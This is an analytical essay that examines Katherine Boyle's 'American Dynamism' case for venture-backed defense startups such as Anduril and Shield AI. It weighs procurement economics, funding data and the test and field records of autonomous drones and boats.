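# Katherine Boyle on Anduril and defense startups as models for American Dynamism

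## Katherine Boyle and her argument for American Dynamism

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist. She chooses young companies for an investment fund to buy shares in, knowing that most will fail and hoping that one or two grow very large. She is a general partner at the California firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where she co-founded and named American Dynamism, its practice for companies in defense, manufacturing and other fields close to government. A leading example of such a company is Anduril, a weapons maker founded in 2017. A sale of staff shares valued it at about $90 billion, as Dina reported in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026).

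Boyle came to investing from journalism. Her official biography, a16z's *Katherine Boyle*, lists a job as a reporter at The Washington Post, an MBA from Stanford and a partnership at the venture firm General Catalyst, where she co-led investments in companies at their start. A speaker's biography, StepStone Group's *Katherine Boyle*, lists Anduril among them. General Catalyst first invested in Anduril in its 2017 seed round (the first outside money a startup raises). According to the firm's *The Story of Anduril* (2025), most venture capitalists then saw defense as a slow market dominated by entrenched suppliers.

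*The investment thesis behind Anduril* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) excerpts a podcast in which Boyle explains that bet. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), she said, did not know how to buy commercial products off the shelf, and nobody in 70 years had built a defense contractor as large as the founders wanted. But the team had experience at Palantir, a data-analysis company with intelligence agencies among its customers, and at Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets. From the beginning, Boyle was betting on a change in the Pentagon as well as on Anduril. She reasoned that if the team could change what the Pentagon buys and how it buys, Anduril would become "an extraordinarily massive company".

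### Anduril and Shield AI

Anduril makes drones, missile engines and radar systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Its Lattice software combines data from cameras, radars and other sensors into a single command system. Revenue reached $2.2 billion in 2025. In *Anduril* (2019), a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen announced his firm's first investment in the company, alongside existing shareholders Founders Fund and General Catalyst. a16z also co-led the $5 billion round in May 2026. When Boyle changed firms around the start of 2022, she moved from one Anduril shareholder to another.

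Shield AI, a San Diego company founded in 2015, sells Hivemind, software that flies aircraft autonomously, and two aircraft, the V-BAT and the X-BAT. a16z led its $10.5 million Series A in April 2017, when the product was a drone that searched buildings without a remote pilot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shield AI raises $10.5m to build terrorist-hunting drones* (2017). In March 2026 the company raised money at a $12.7 billion valuation. Shield AI (2026) does not name a16z among the investors in that round, though its list ends in "and others". a16z's *Careers at Shield AI* still lists the company under American Dynamism.

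### What the term covers

In *Building American Dynamism*, Boyle (2022) starts from the columnist Ross Douthat's argument that the United States is decadent, with failing institutions and stagnant technology. She agrees that institutions are failing, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan as proof, but argues that technology is the only sector of the economy to have kept its vitality over 25 years. She concludes that renewal must come from "technologists building companies that support the national interest", which she calls American Dynamism.

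That broad definition covers housing, education and public safety as well as weapons. She argues that these fields are all so heavily regulated that the government is a customer, a competitor or both. For defense, she lists "Anduril, Shield, Skydio" in a parenthesis (Skydio makes drones) and does not discuss them further. a16z already held stakes in all three, as Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) disclosed the same day in *Investing in American Dynamism*.

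Boyle's definition is loose, but she excludes three categories. The first is "govtech", meaning products that make bureaucratic operations slightly more efficient. Anduril also sells to the government, so the difference seems to be scale. In a January 2022 interview, Acquisition Talk's *Katherine Boyle*, she objected that govtech companies neither fix much nor grow into very large businesses. The second is ESG, the practice of judging investments by environmental, social and governance criteria, which she regards as a scheme handed down by the United Nations and banks. The third is impact investing, because it allows for different rates of return. American Dynamism companies have to earn returns like any other venture investment, she told the blogger Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, a 2022 interview.

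Pentagon officials like "dual-use" companies, which sell the same technology to the military and to ordinary businesses. Boyle thinks this works in cybersecurity, where a company first learns to sell to large enterprises and then, with 50 or 100 employees, hires a separate team for federal sales. But a young company that starts with defense would need to run two sales operations at once, each with its own buyers and habits, before it had mastered either. She told the podcast's host, Eric Lofgren, that she could not name an early-stage company that had done both.

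Anduril itself is an awkward case for Boyle's claim. In October 2019, when the company was two years old, Andreessen wrote that it already worked with commercial customers who needed to guard pipelines and nuclear plants. Boyle could fairly reply that Anduril was not really pursuing two missions, because a tower that monitors a pipeline is much the same product as one that monitors a border. But that reply narrows her claim to the difficulty of serving buyers with different needs, and some defense products will have civilian buyers whose needs are similar to the government's.

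### The argument in four premises

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction from Boyle's essay, interviews and later remarks. She has not set out her case in this form.

1. *Engineering talent and risk capital have moved to startups.* "Our most talented technologists typically don't work within government," she told Noahpinion, and her essay describes venture capitalists as "better at taking on risk and allocating capital than agencies in Washington".
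2. *Venture-backed companies build faster and at lower cost than the primes*, the few large firms, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold most major US weapons contracts directly. The best startup teams, she told Acquisition Talk, can meet the Pentagon's requirements "in five days versus five years".
3. *Their autonomous systems deter war and make it more precise.* "This is so much about deterrence," she said on a conference panel that Mathews covered in *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says 'Ukraine changed everything'* (2024); if war does come, it should be fought "in as precise a way as possible".
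4. *What pays investors also serves the country.* "We're in the business of value creation," she said in a 2023 speech that The Free Press published, adding that America and its allies are "best off when we're building technology companies that support the national interest".

Boyle is emphatic about speed but says much less about cost. She credits private investment with cheaper rocket launches, and she agreed with Smith that competition reduces waste. Andreessen made the explicit cost argument for Anduril in 2019. He wrote that the company pays for its own research before it sells anything, whereas the taxpayer carries the risk under cost-plus contracts, which repay a maker's costs and add a fee.

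Premise 2 also doesn't follow from premise 1, though premise 1 makes it plausible. Talented engineers with plenty of money might still take as long as Lockheed to build a missile.

### Has the money moved?

Defense startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, exceeding the full-year record of $9.6 billion set in 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, recalled in DFJ Growth's *Anduril Raises $5B Series H Funding Round* that defense "was not a category that attracted significant venture investment" when the company began.

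General Catalyst put the US defense budget for fiscal 2019 at $716 billion, so those record five months come to about 2% of one year's military spending. Anduril's $90 billion valuation is about 41 times its 2025 revenue, so investors are paying for orders they expect it to win later. The valuation can therefore make Anduril seem closer in size to Lockheed than it is. Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July 2026, as Jeans and Wang reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (2026).

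Boyle argues that the money is available and that venture capitalists spend it better than the government does. Her evidence is that over two decades, venture-backed American companies received roughly $1 trillion, while the War on Terror and the failed effort to build a working Afghan state cost $6 trillion. She attributes the difference in results to "incentives, not investment".

The comparison does not support that conclusion. War spending pays for troops, fuel, transport and combat against an enemy who is trying to make the effort fail. A venture fund picks its own projects, abandons the ones that disappoint and measures success by the value of its shares. Presidents and Congress, not the officials who buy equipment, also chose the wars. Because the task, the opposition and the measure of success all differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap in results comes from incentives. Returns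 on software companies don't show whether venture capitalists would have stabilized Afghanistan for $6 trillion. A fair test would compare projects with the same task, such as two drones built to the same requirement, one with private money and one under a government development contract. Rocket launches, which Boyle also mentions, come much closer to this because a buyer can compare prices for the same service.

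She made a more modest and more convincing case to Acquisition Talk. She advised the Pentagon not to try to pick teams at the founding stage, which she called "pure venture risk that venture capitalists should take". In her view, investors should lose their own money on the early failures, and the Pentagon should buy from companies that have already met its requirements. This argument requires only that investors be willing to take early losses, not that they be wiser than officials in general, and the funding figures suggest that for now they are willing.

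### Have the engineers moved?

Boyle dates the talent problem to 1973, when the draft ended. Before then, she says, rich and poor served together, including Elvis Presley, and graduates of Yale and Princeton built the CIA. Afterward, the privileged lost the habit of public service and went to Wall Street or into technology, which left Washington with an aging governing class. Unlike China, the United States cannot compel its best engineers to work with the state, and Boyle doubts that the old ethos will return. She therefore argues that the government has to go where the talent is, and she says the best recruits from the top 20 engineering programs are joining or founding startups.

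Boyle's argument about the draft is historically shaky, because college students could defer service for much of the Vietnam War, so the draft was already a poor leveler before it ended. A bigger problem is that the draft supplied people to the armed forces, not to private contractors such as Lockheed. Even if its end explains why fewer gifted people enter government, Boyle needs a separate reason to think that they avoid the *primes*, which are private companies and can pay what they like.

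Boyle says the prime contractors do hardly any research and development, having grown since the 1990s by buying competitors and small firms that held contracts. She also points to the stock market, where none of the six most valuable American companies was a technology company in 1996 and all six were by 2022. Their rise suggests where ambitious engineers went, but these giants compete with startups for the same graduates, so it is weak evidence about recruitment at a young drone maker.

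Better evidence comes from the companies. Anduril doubled its workforce in 2025, according to Jeans and Wang, which would be hard if engineers shunned it. General Catalyst observed that the largest contractors could not recruit the best technical people. Nini Hamrick, a former intelligence officer, said on the 2024 panel that her team had bought software from a small set of primes, "none of whom are software companies", and that this led her to co-found Vannevar Labs. These are informed witnesses, but General Catalyst owns Anduril shares, and Boyle had backed Vannevar Labs while she worked at General Catalyst.

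Neither the essay nor the podcast gives hiring figures that would settle the matter, such as where engineering graduates go, by employer, and how many leave the primes for startups. A doubled headcount doesn't show where the new people came from or how good they are. Boyle (2024), in *Investing in Saronic*, praises a maker of unmanned boats for engineers drawn from Anduril, SpaceX and Liquid Robotics. Those engineers moved among newer technology companies, which could just as well mean that the companies are competing for a limited pool of talent. Boyle also weakened the contrast when she conceded to Lofgren that the Pentagon officials who make decisions about technology are "extremely talented".

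She is also unclear about when the shift happened. In January 2022 she told Lofgren that many young engineers already wanted to work on the Pentagon's problems. In October 2024 she said that the war in Ukraine, which began a month after that interview, "changed everything" about how young people saw such work, and she recalled being "laughed out of rooms" for asking whether companies sold to the Pentagon. These accounts can both be true if a few committed founders came first and more people followed later. But in that case, much of the movement that premise 1 describes came after the essay, and the war was a large part of the reason.

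### After the invasion of Ukraine

Boyle gave her own account of that turn in her speech of November 15, 2023, at a defense investment summit in Washington. Two years earlier, she had warned that startups would give up on the Pentagon unless it bought faster. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and, she said, the prediction "became a moot point". But in the Noahpinion interview, which took place after the invasion, she still feared that capital and software talent would go elsewhere within 18 months.

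The larger change is in the purpose of American Dynamism. In the 2022 essay, Boyle argues mostly from comparative advantage, since startups have the people and money that government lacks. She turns to American values only briefly, at the end, but in the speech they become her main argument. There she treats defense technology as a means to dynamism itself, which she defines as "growth, movement, momentum, and opportunity". She says the name American Dynamism stands for "real, civilizational truth", and that America stands for an order its allies also want. She lists ways to defeat the United States without firing a shot, including fentanyl, TikTok, hostility to builders and the loss of religious faith. If the country loses, she says, it will be because it doubts its inheritance, since it already knows how to build missiles and drone swarms.

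This makes the argument harder to test. Delivery times, prices and hiring records can help show whether startups outperform prime contractors, but not whether Americans believe in their civilization. A listener could agree with the whole speech and still think that Lockheed, rather than a startup, should build the missiles.

Boyle's view of the deadline startups face also changed. In January 2022 she described a financial one, since a startup raises money every 18 to 24 months and fails if it has no large order to show investors. In her July 2024 post on Saronic, the deadline came from a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. She wrote that the company had to be ready by 2027 "because Xi Jinping has set our production timeline".

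## Anduril's business model and the case for production contracts

Boyle's second premise is that venture-backed companies build weapons faster and more cheaply than the primes. But in the 2021 podcast, she explained her bet on Anduril mostly by talking about selling to a Pentagon that was not used to buying finished products. She said the bet looked better with every funding round because there were "more products they've built, more customers they can reference" (quoted in Acquisition Talk). She also pointed out that no new contractor on that scale had emerged in 70 years, but this is an ambiguous reason to invest, since it could mean that nobody good had tried or that the buyer shuts newcomers out.

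### Building first and selling afterward

In a conventional weapons program, the Pentagon specifies what it wants, hires a contractor to develop it, and pays as the work proceeds. Anduril instead tries to use investors' money to develop products it thinks the military needs, then sell them at a set price. Because no government contract paid for a product's design, the company normally keeps the rights to it and can sell the product to several customers. Buyers then depend on the company for upgrades.

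Marc Knez, who teaches strategy at the University of Chicago's business school, described an early case in Chicago Booth Review's *Can Anduril Disrupt the US Defense Industry?* (2026). Boeing had won a large contract for a surveillance system on the Mexican border and put up expensive custom-made towers. The project went far over budget, and the system didn't work very well. Anduril offered cheap, movable towers and Lattice, which could distinguish a person from a cow without anyone watching a screen. It had developed both without a government contract, and it charged a subscription.

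Reusing the software makes the model more attractive. Suppose Lattice cost $100 million to develop. If Anduril sold only border towers, they would have to earn back the whole sum, but if it sold ten products that run on Lattice, each would have to earn back $10 million. Knez says Anduril now builds about ten different things and that putting Lattice to a new use costs essentially nothing. That estimate is surely too low for a weapon, because engineers have to connect the software to each new aircraft or boat and test it, but the saving could still be large.

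Selling the software alone proved difficult. By Knez's account, Pentagon officials were used to paying for physical objects and could not work out what a program should cost, so Anduril began making the objects too. Another copy of Lattice costs almost nothing to produce, but each additional drone needs an airframe, an engine and workers to assemble it. As Anduril earns more from hardware, its costs will look more like those of a prime contractor.

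### Who pays when costs rise

A prime might not want to work this way because a cheaper design can reduce its profit. With a 10% fee, a $3 billion cost-plus program earns the contractor $300 million. Doing the same job for $150 million would earn it $15 million, or 95% less.

Federal law bans fees that rise as a percentage of actual costs, so the contractor and the government normally set the fee in dollars, based on an estimate made at the start. This means the contractor gains from winning approval for a big program, but a later overrun usually adds nothing to its fee. The common complaint that contractors profit from every overrun is therefore overstated, although the government does pay for the overruns.

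If the government and a company both expect a system to cost $100 million, the government could offer a cost-plus contract with a $10 million fee or a fixed-price contract for $110 million. It could also wait for a company to develop the system with its own money.

| Case | Government pays | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, work costs $80 million | $90 million | +$10 million |
| Cost-plus, work costs $150 million | $160 million | +$10 million |
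| Fixed price, work costs $80 million | $110 million | +$30 million |
| Fixed price, work costs $150 million | $110 million | −$40 million |
| Company spends $150 million of its own, finds no buyer | Nothing | −$150 million |

In the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* (2026), Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray describe startups as a "privately financed reserve" for the military. Investors carry much of the early cost and risk, which Berkenstock and Gray see as a large part of what startups offer.

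But investors expect to get that money back. If a company develops four products at $50 million each and sells only one, that product has to bring in $200 million above its manufacturing cost before investors earn anything. The Pentagon is the most likely buyer, so taxpayers may pay for some of the failed products through the price of the successful one. A competitor with a similar product limits how much the company can charge.

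Fixed-price contracts have also long been standard among established contractors (Fortune, 2026). Boeing agreed in 2011 to develop the KC-46 tanker aircraft under one and has since lost billions of dollars on it. The contract spared the Air Force most of the overrun, but the tankers still came late and with defects. Anduril differs mainly in paying for development before anyone has agreed to buy.

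### Boyle's case for choosing winners

A startup that works this way can finish a good product and go bankrupt waiting for an order. The gap between a working prototype and a production contract is known as the valley of death. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, told Breaking Defense for *Silicon Valley warns the Pentagon*, its report from a December 2021 defense conference, that a startup has enough cash for 18 to 24 months, but the Pentagon can take more than three years to get from a draft budget to a contract. He also said that production contracts were harder to get than ever, even though research money had never been easier to get.

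Boyle told Acquisition Talk that companies die at Series B, usually their third round of fundraising. At the seed stage, a startup has a few million dollars from investors and perhaps a small research contract. In the next round, Series A, investors count such contracts as signs of future customers and accept that the company might fail. By Series B, the company is two to four years old and has a working product, and investors want to see somebody buying it in quantity, which more research money doesn't show.

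Boyle blames the way the Pentagon spreads its money. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had said that more than 2,500 businesses won small research contracts that year. She called the number "insane to a venture capitalist" and doubted that there were even 50 good companies. Investors call spreading money this widely "spray and pray". She proposed that the Pentagon give $100 million to five companies instead of 1,000. Each would then get a $20 million production contract rather than $100,000, which might not pay one good engineer for a year.

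In her account, the $20 million matters mostly as a signal. Investors see that the Pentagon wants the product and put in more money of their own, so the Pentagon has "king made" the company.

Boyle's comparison with venture capital is weaker than she suggests. She objects that a fund with a hundred tiny stakes will own too little of the one company that succeeds. The Pentagon doesn't own shares in its suppliers, so backing many of them doesn't have this drawback. It wants equipment, and small contracts are a fairly cheap way to find out who can make it. Boyle's argument works better without the analogy. A manufacturer needs a large order before it can sensibly build a factory, and $100,000 grants to other companies don't give it one, however many there are. She doesn't object to competitive trials, but she complains that companies win them and still get no order.

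However, $20 million may not be enough. Acquisition Talk's *Time is running out for DoD with Silicon Valley* considered a more generous case, in which the Pentagon splits a $100 million fund between two companies. Each would have to live on its $50 million for two or three years while officials set up a program. It would then have to compete against Lockheed or Northrop Grumman and wait about two more years for the award. On this view, the money delays the valley of death without eliminating it. Boyle expects private investors to fund companies through the wait, but they will do so only as long as they believe the order is coming.

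The available figures on the valley are hard to interpret. Government auditors reviewed 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, made between 2016 and 2023. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that 14% of all the awards had led to production, compared with 51% of completed prototypes. The lower figure includes prototypes that were still unfinished. Both rates may be too low, because the Pentagon doesn't track prototypes that lead to ordinary contracts. Roughly even odds for a completed prototype are much better than the phrase "valley of death" suggests, but they could still reasonably frighten a company that has spent all its money to get there.

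### Would the winners become new primes?

Boyle criticizes the mergers that built the primes, and says that about 10,000 companies left the defense sector in a decade. But she also told Lofgren that "concentration is actually a good thing in our world", meaning venture capital, where investors like to see one or two leaders in a field. Concentration among defense startups could repeat the problem she criticizes. If the Pentagon chooses five startups and private investors follow, a better company founded two years later will face rivals that already have factories and trained users.

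Her partial reply is that the primes bought small firms for their contracts, while the startups she favors would have to show that their technology worked. Anduril's record partly fits this. In 2023 it bought Blue Force Technologies, whose drone became the FQ-44, now Anduril's aircraft for the Air Force. Boyle would presumably count buying a design as investing in innovation, but the purchase also left one fewer independent aircraft company.

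Five new suppliers would still mean more competition in the short run than five primes alone, but whether that lasts depends on how the Pentagon buys afterward. In June 2026 the Air Force gave both Anduril and General Atomics production contracts for uncrewed combat aircraft (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). The Air Force wants roughly 1,000 of these aircraft and has asked for close to $1 billion to start buying them. Six vendors hold separate contracts for the software that flies the aircraft, and the Air Force plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027. If it keeps both aircraft makers in production and can replace the software without replacing the aircraft, it can have a few large suppliers without depending on any one of them.

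This is also some of the best evidence for premise 2. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman, and two years later it was ordering production. But General Atomics is a private company that has made military drones for decades without venture capital, so the result is clearer evidence against the three primes than for Boyle's way of financing a company. The Air Force had also paid to develop and test prototypes, so Anduril did not carry all the risk.

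### The two-year warning

The day before the December 2021 conference, Boyle wrote on Twitter that the Pentagon had "at most, two years before founders walk away and private capital dries up". She asked for production contracts, which she said did not have to be big. She also wanted to change the incentives of procurement officers, who she thought were punished for betting on a young company. She wrote that roughly $2 billion of venture capital had gone to defense-focused companies in the previous 12 months.

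Investors kept funding defense startups after Boyle's deadline passed. S&P Global counted 414 venture investments in these companies in 2020 and a peak of 629 in 2024. The value of the deals reached $29 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total.

Other providers give very different amounts for 2025. PitchBook's total is $49.1 billion, including companies whose technology also has civilian uses, while CB Insights counts $17.9 billion in equity funding, according to *2025 Was a Breakout Year for Defense Tech Startups*. Crunchbase has $9.6 billion. Because these totals differ fivefold, no single one deserves much weight, and comparing one provider's figure with another's from a different year would be misleading. Still, PitchBook and CB Insights both show a steep rise from 2024 to 2025. Funding later reached a quarterly record, which Garfinkle (2026) reported in November in *Defense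 tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*.

The timing of the Pentagon's spending doesn't fit very well with a defense Boyle could offer, that her prediction failed because the Pentagon heeded it as a warning. In 2023, the year her deadline expired, the Pentagon spent $856.3 million on 99 leading startups, excluding SpaceX, or less than $9 million each on average. Its spending rose to nearly $2 billion in 2024, which was still under 1% of its budget, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Spending On Startups Doubles But Remains Scant Overall, SVDG Report Says*. Investors stayed while orders remained small, and the war in Ukraine, which Boyle has credited, probably gave them a reason to expect bigger ones.

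Her prediction that many startups would go out of business is harder to check. FitzGerald points out that private investors don't advertise their failures. Total funding can also rise while most of it goes to a few companies. Anduril's $5 billion round in May 2026 equaled about a third of all the funding Crunchbase counted in the first five months of the year.

Boyle told Lofgren that successes by companies like SpaceX and Palantir would not be enough, because their billionaire founders could afford to wait for the government. Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey was also already rich, from selling Oculus to Facebook, and the company had well-connected investors from the start. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that an engineer with a good drone and two years of cash could survive too.

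In October 2026 FitzGerald warned again that startups were running out of time and that capital might leave the sector. Two investors who spoke to Garfinkle, Mina Faltas and Aidan Madigan-Curtis, worried instead that newcomers were investing heavily to chase signals rather than capabilities. Boyle's proposal relies on investors reacting to signals. If they overreact, a modest contract could attract far more capital than the product justifies.

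### Anduril's finances and contracts

The figure of $2.2 billion for Anduril's 2025 revenue comes from the company itself. As a private company, Anduril doesn't have to publish its accounts, and revenue alone doesn't show whether its sales cover what it spends on development and factories. Outsiders therefore can't easily test the model's central claim, that a company can pay for its own research and still sell cheaply.

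The staff share sale behind Anduril's $90 billion valuation was capped at about $1.3 billion, Dina reported. The money goes to the sellers, so it doesn't pay for new production. In July the company had also been discussing a two-stage funding round in which investors would commit in advance to a second purchase at a higher price, possibly tied to financial targets, according to Jeans and Wang. Lockheed's annual sales exceed $70 billion. At Lockheed's ratio of value to sales, Anduril would need revenue of around $50 billion to justify its valuation.

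Anduril's largest contract by headline value is a March 2026 Army agreement worth up to $20 billion. The U.S. Army (2026) called this "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". Matthew Steckman, the company's president, said of the agreement in Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026): "There's no money attached to it". The agreement runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for five more. It replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, so some of the $20 billion would be business that Anduril already had. The first order was for $87 million, about 0.4% of the maximum.

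The agreement may matter more for how it works. Steckman compared it to an ordering guide from which any federal buyer can choose Anduril's commercial products. The terms and fixed prices are already settled, with volume discounts, and buyers no longer pay another contractor's markup for reselling Anduril's equipment. This is close to the change in the Pentagon that Boyle was betting on in 2017. The Army says the agreement will not replace competition on future programs, but a busy official may find it easier to order from Anduril's list than to start a new contract with a company that has no such list.

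Other awards have a similar gap between the contract ceiling and the amount ordered. In October 2026 the Army agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend a command system built on Lattice to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The base period is worth $162.8 million, or 9% of the total (McMiler, 2026, *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*). By contrast, *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware* (Singsit, 2026) describes a delivery order for the hardware and shelters of an Army intelligence system.

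The same month, Anduril announced a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion connected with a new shipyard. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, reports that the yard, in Baltimore County, Maryland, will help build attack submarines. The submarines are an existing Navy design, so Anduril will be working on somebody else's product for a customer that has already committed to it. This is much closer to a prime contractor's ordinary business than the border towers were.

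All startups together still win far less contract money than the primes. The Pentagon signs contracts worth more than $450 billion a year, and the five largest primes received 30% of the total in 2024, according to FitzGerald. That is about $135 billion. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) reported that the hundred leading startups won $4.3 billion in 2025, up 22% from the year before.

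### Why does procurement fail?

Boyle thinks the main obstacle is culture. She told Lofgren in January 2022 that procurement law was "fine" and that officials suffered from "decision paralysis" because choosing Lockheed was always safe for their careers. She has since campaigned to change the law as well. Culture was never the whole problem, because a procurement officer who wants a startup's drone still can't buy it until Congress provides the money, and under the budget timetable that Stephens described, that can take more than three years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise argued in a July commentary that venture capital can't become a lasting part of the defense industry without a dependable budget from Congress, though it also praised the Pentagon's own reforms (CNAS 2026).

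Knez blames the contracts. He has taught managers at a large defense contractor for 20 years and says many of them could see cheaper ways to do things. But their companies' finances depended on cost-plus work, a model he thinks the Pentagon forced on them. If he is right, a lack of talent isn't holding the primes back, and some of them might adapt once the Pentagon starts buying differently. Boyle's case for buying finished products would still hold, but her case for buying them from startups would be weaker.

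Berkenstock and Chung (2025), in *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, take a position between these. They want the Pentagon to time its awards to fit venture funding rounds, which is close to Boyle's advice, but they don't think innovation money alone will produce a new defense industry. Officials who run large weapons programs need their own reasons to work with startups. Berkenstock and Chung would judge success by how many new capabilities reach troops in the field, which is a better test than the amount of money raised or the number of companies funded.

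Critics of the venture model doubt that its incentives suit the customer. Schwarz, in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture capital demands very fast growth and the disruption of existing markets, and asks what happens to military organizations that get caught up in this. Her worry seems reasonable in Anduril's case, since investors who have paid for $50 billion of future revenue need the Pentagon to buy a great deal, whether or not it needs the equipment. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* doubts the Pentagon's plan to field large numbers of simple new systems within 18 months, noting that the F-35 fighter took 23 years to go from conception to approval for full production. That is a good reason to distrust delivery promises in general, but it doesn't favor the primes, since the F-35 is Lockheed's aircraft and Boyle would happily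 use the same example.

Both sides now have to account for manufacturing. In January 2026 PitchBook (2026) concluded that venture-backed defense companies now fail mainly in a "Valley of Production", where they lack the workers, suppliers or factory capacity to make what they have designed, rather than from a lack of early funding. Investors have noticed the problem, and put $4.7 billion into manufacturing-focused defense companies in 2025, up from $2.6 billion in 2024, according to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026). A production contract helps a company raise that money, but the company still has to learn to run an assembly line.

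Knez says the primes are waiting for Anduril to stumble at exactly this point. Anduril plans to build hardware from interchangeable modules so that it can make and update each system cheaply. As of August 2026, Knez thought it would probably succeed, but said "they haven't proven this yet".

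## Autonomous weapons and sensors: performance and human control

Boyle's third premise is that these companies' autonomous systems deter war and make it more precise. Both effects require weapons that work, so the companies' test and field records matter as much as their contracts. Precision also depends on who picks the target, which she has discussed much less.

### How a border tower raises an alert

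Pulitzer Center's *The Future of the Border Is Even More Dystopian Than You Thought* (2024) describes Anduril's border tower as a 33-foot telescoping pole with a radar and cameras. When the radar detects movement, a camera turns toward the spot, and software trained on labeled images estimates whether the object is a person, a vehicle or an animal. Anduril's Lattice software combines the readings into a track, which records one object's position and direction over time. A Border Patrol agent therefore sees one moving dot on a map instead of forty separate radar returns, and gets an alert with a picture.

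The agent then decides what to do. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) quotes a document from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which operates the towers, that leaves the agent to choose between "further investigation or dismissal". (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital-rights group that opposes the towers.)

Any of these steps can fail on its own. The radar can miss someone in a gully, the software can mislabel a track, and an agent can see a correct alert but have nobody to send. Lattice does much the same job on a battlefield, where the tracked object may be a truck and the response may be a missile.

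### Flying without GPS or radio

A drone normally gets its position from GPS satellites and its orders by radio, and an enemy can jam both. Shield AI designed its Hivemind software to keep an aircraft flying when that happens. Onboard sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Software can use these measurements to estimate how far the aircraft has traveled, but small errors add up. If the speed estimate is off by one meter per second, the position estimate is off by 600 meters after ten minutes. Cameras can correct this drift by following features on the ground. The software then plans a route toward a goal that a person set before takeoff, and changes the route if something is in the way.

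When the radio is out, nobody can change the aircraft's goal or view its sensor data. This matters little for an unarmed V-BAT taking pictures, but before an armed aircraft launches, somebody has to decide whether it may attack while out of contact.

Shield AI says a V-BAT flew through Russian jamming in Ukraine in 2024 and found an air-defense launcher, which Ukrainian forces then struck. In that case, software helped fly the aircraft and people decided to attack.

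Hivemind has also flown on the FQ-44, which Anduril calls Fury. Fury first flew on October 31, 2025. In September 2026 Anduril said it could not begin production without money from the fiscal 2027 budget, according to the news digest Newsroom America. Fury has no combat record, so the evidence for it is limited to test flights and the Air Force's decision to buy it.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

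In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal account from that November excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stopped. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody fixed the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

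Stopping may have been the right response to bad inputs, since a boat that kept moving could have hit someone. But the stopped boats were a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and in a war they would have been easy targets. The sailors' complaint about Anduril's guidance is more worrying than the stoppage, because crews can work around a known fault only if the company tells them about it.

The same month, Reuters reported two crashes in Air Force tests of Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry sensors or a warhead. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that one fell from 2.4 kilometers and another spiraled into the ground. Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, had also come down during Army training in Germany in January 2025. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025) reports that Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction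 and said it had fixed the problem, but an Army major said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, and that test failures were "a natural – and intentional – part of that process". This is a reasonable defense of crashes on a test range, since a company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently. Boyle's case for speed also assumes that startups will try things sooner. But without a list of the tests and their results, outsiders can't tell whether a few crashes in hundreds of tests is a good rate or whether it is improving.

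That defense is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were using the drones in combat. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones there in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that they crashed and missed their targets so often that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. The Daily Upside reported that Ukrainian personnel also found that the Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Britain still announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send Ukraine more Altius drones.

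A Ukrainian minister said that 96% of the million drones deployed to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, which shows that Ukraine got most of its drones from local workshops and not from American companies of the kind Boyle backs. Critics of Western drones often cite this figure, but it is weak evidence about quality because it counts a $500 quadcopter the same as an expensive long-range drone.

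Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed established contractors for the bad press. "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry," he said in Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, adding that incumbents were "gonna fight dirty". He may be right about the incumbents, but the Navy report came from sailors, and the complaints about Ghost came from Ukrainians who had used it.

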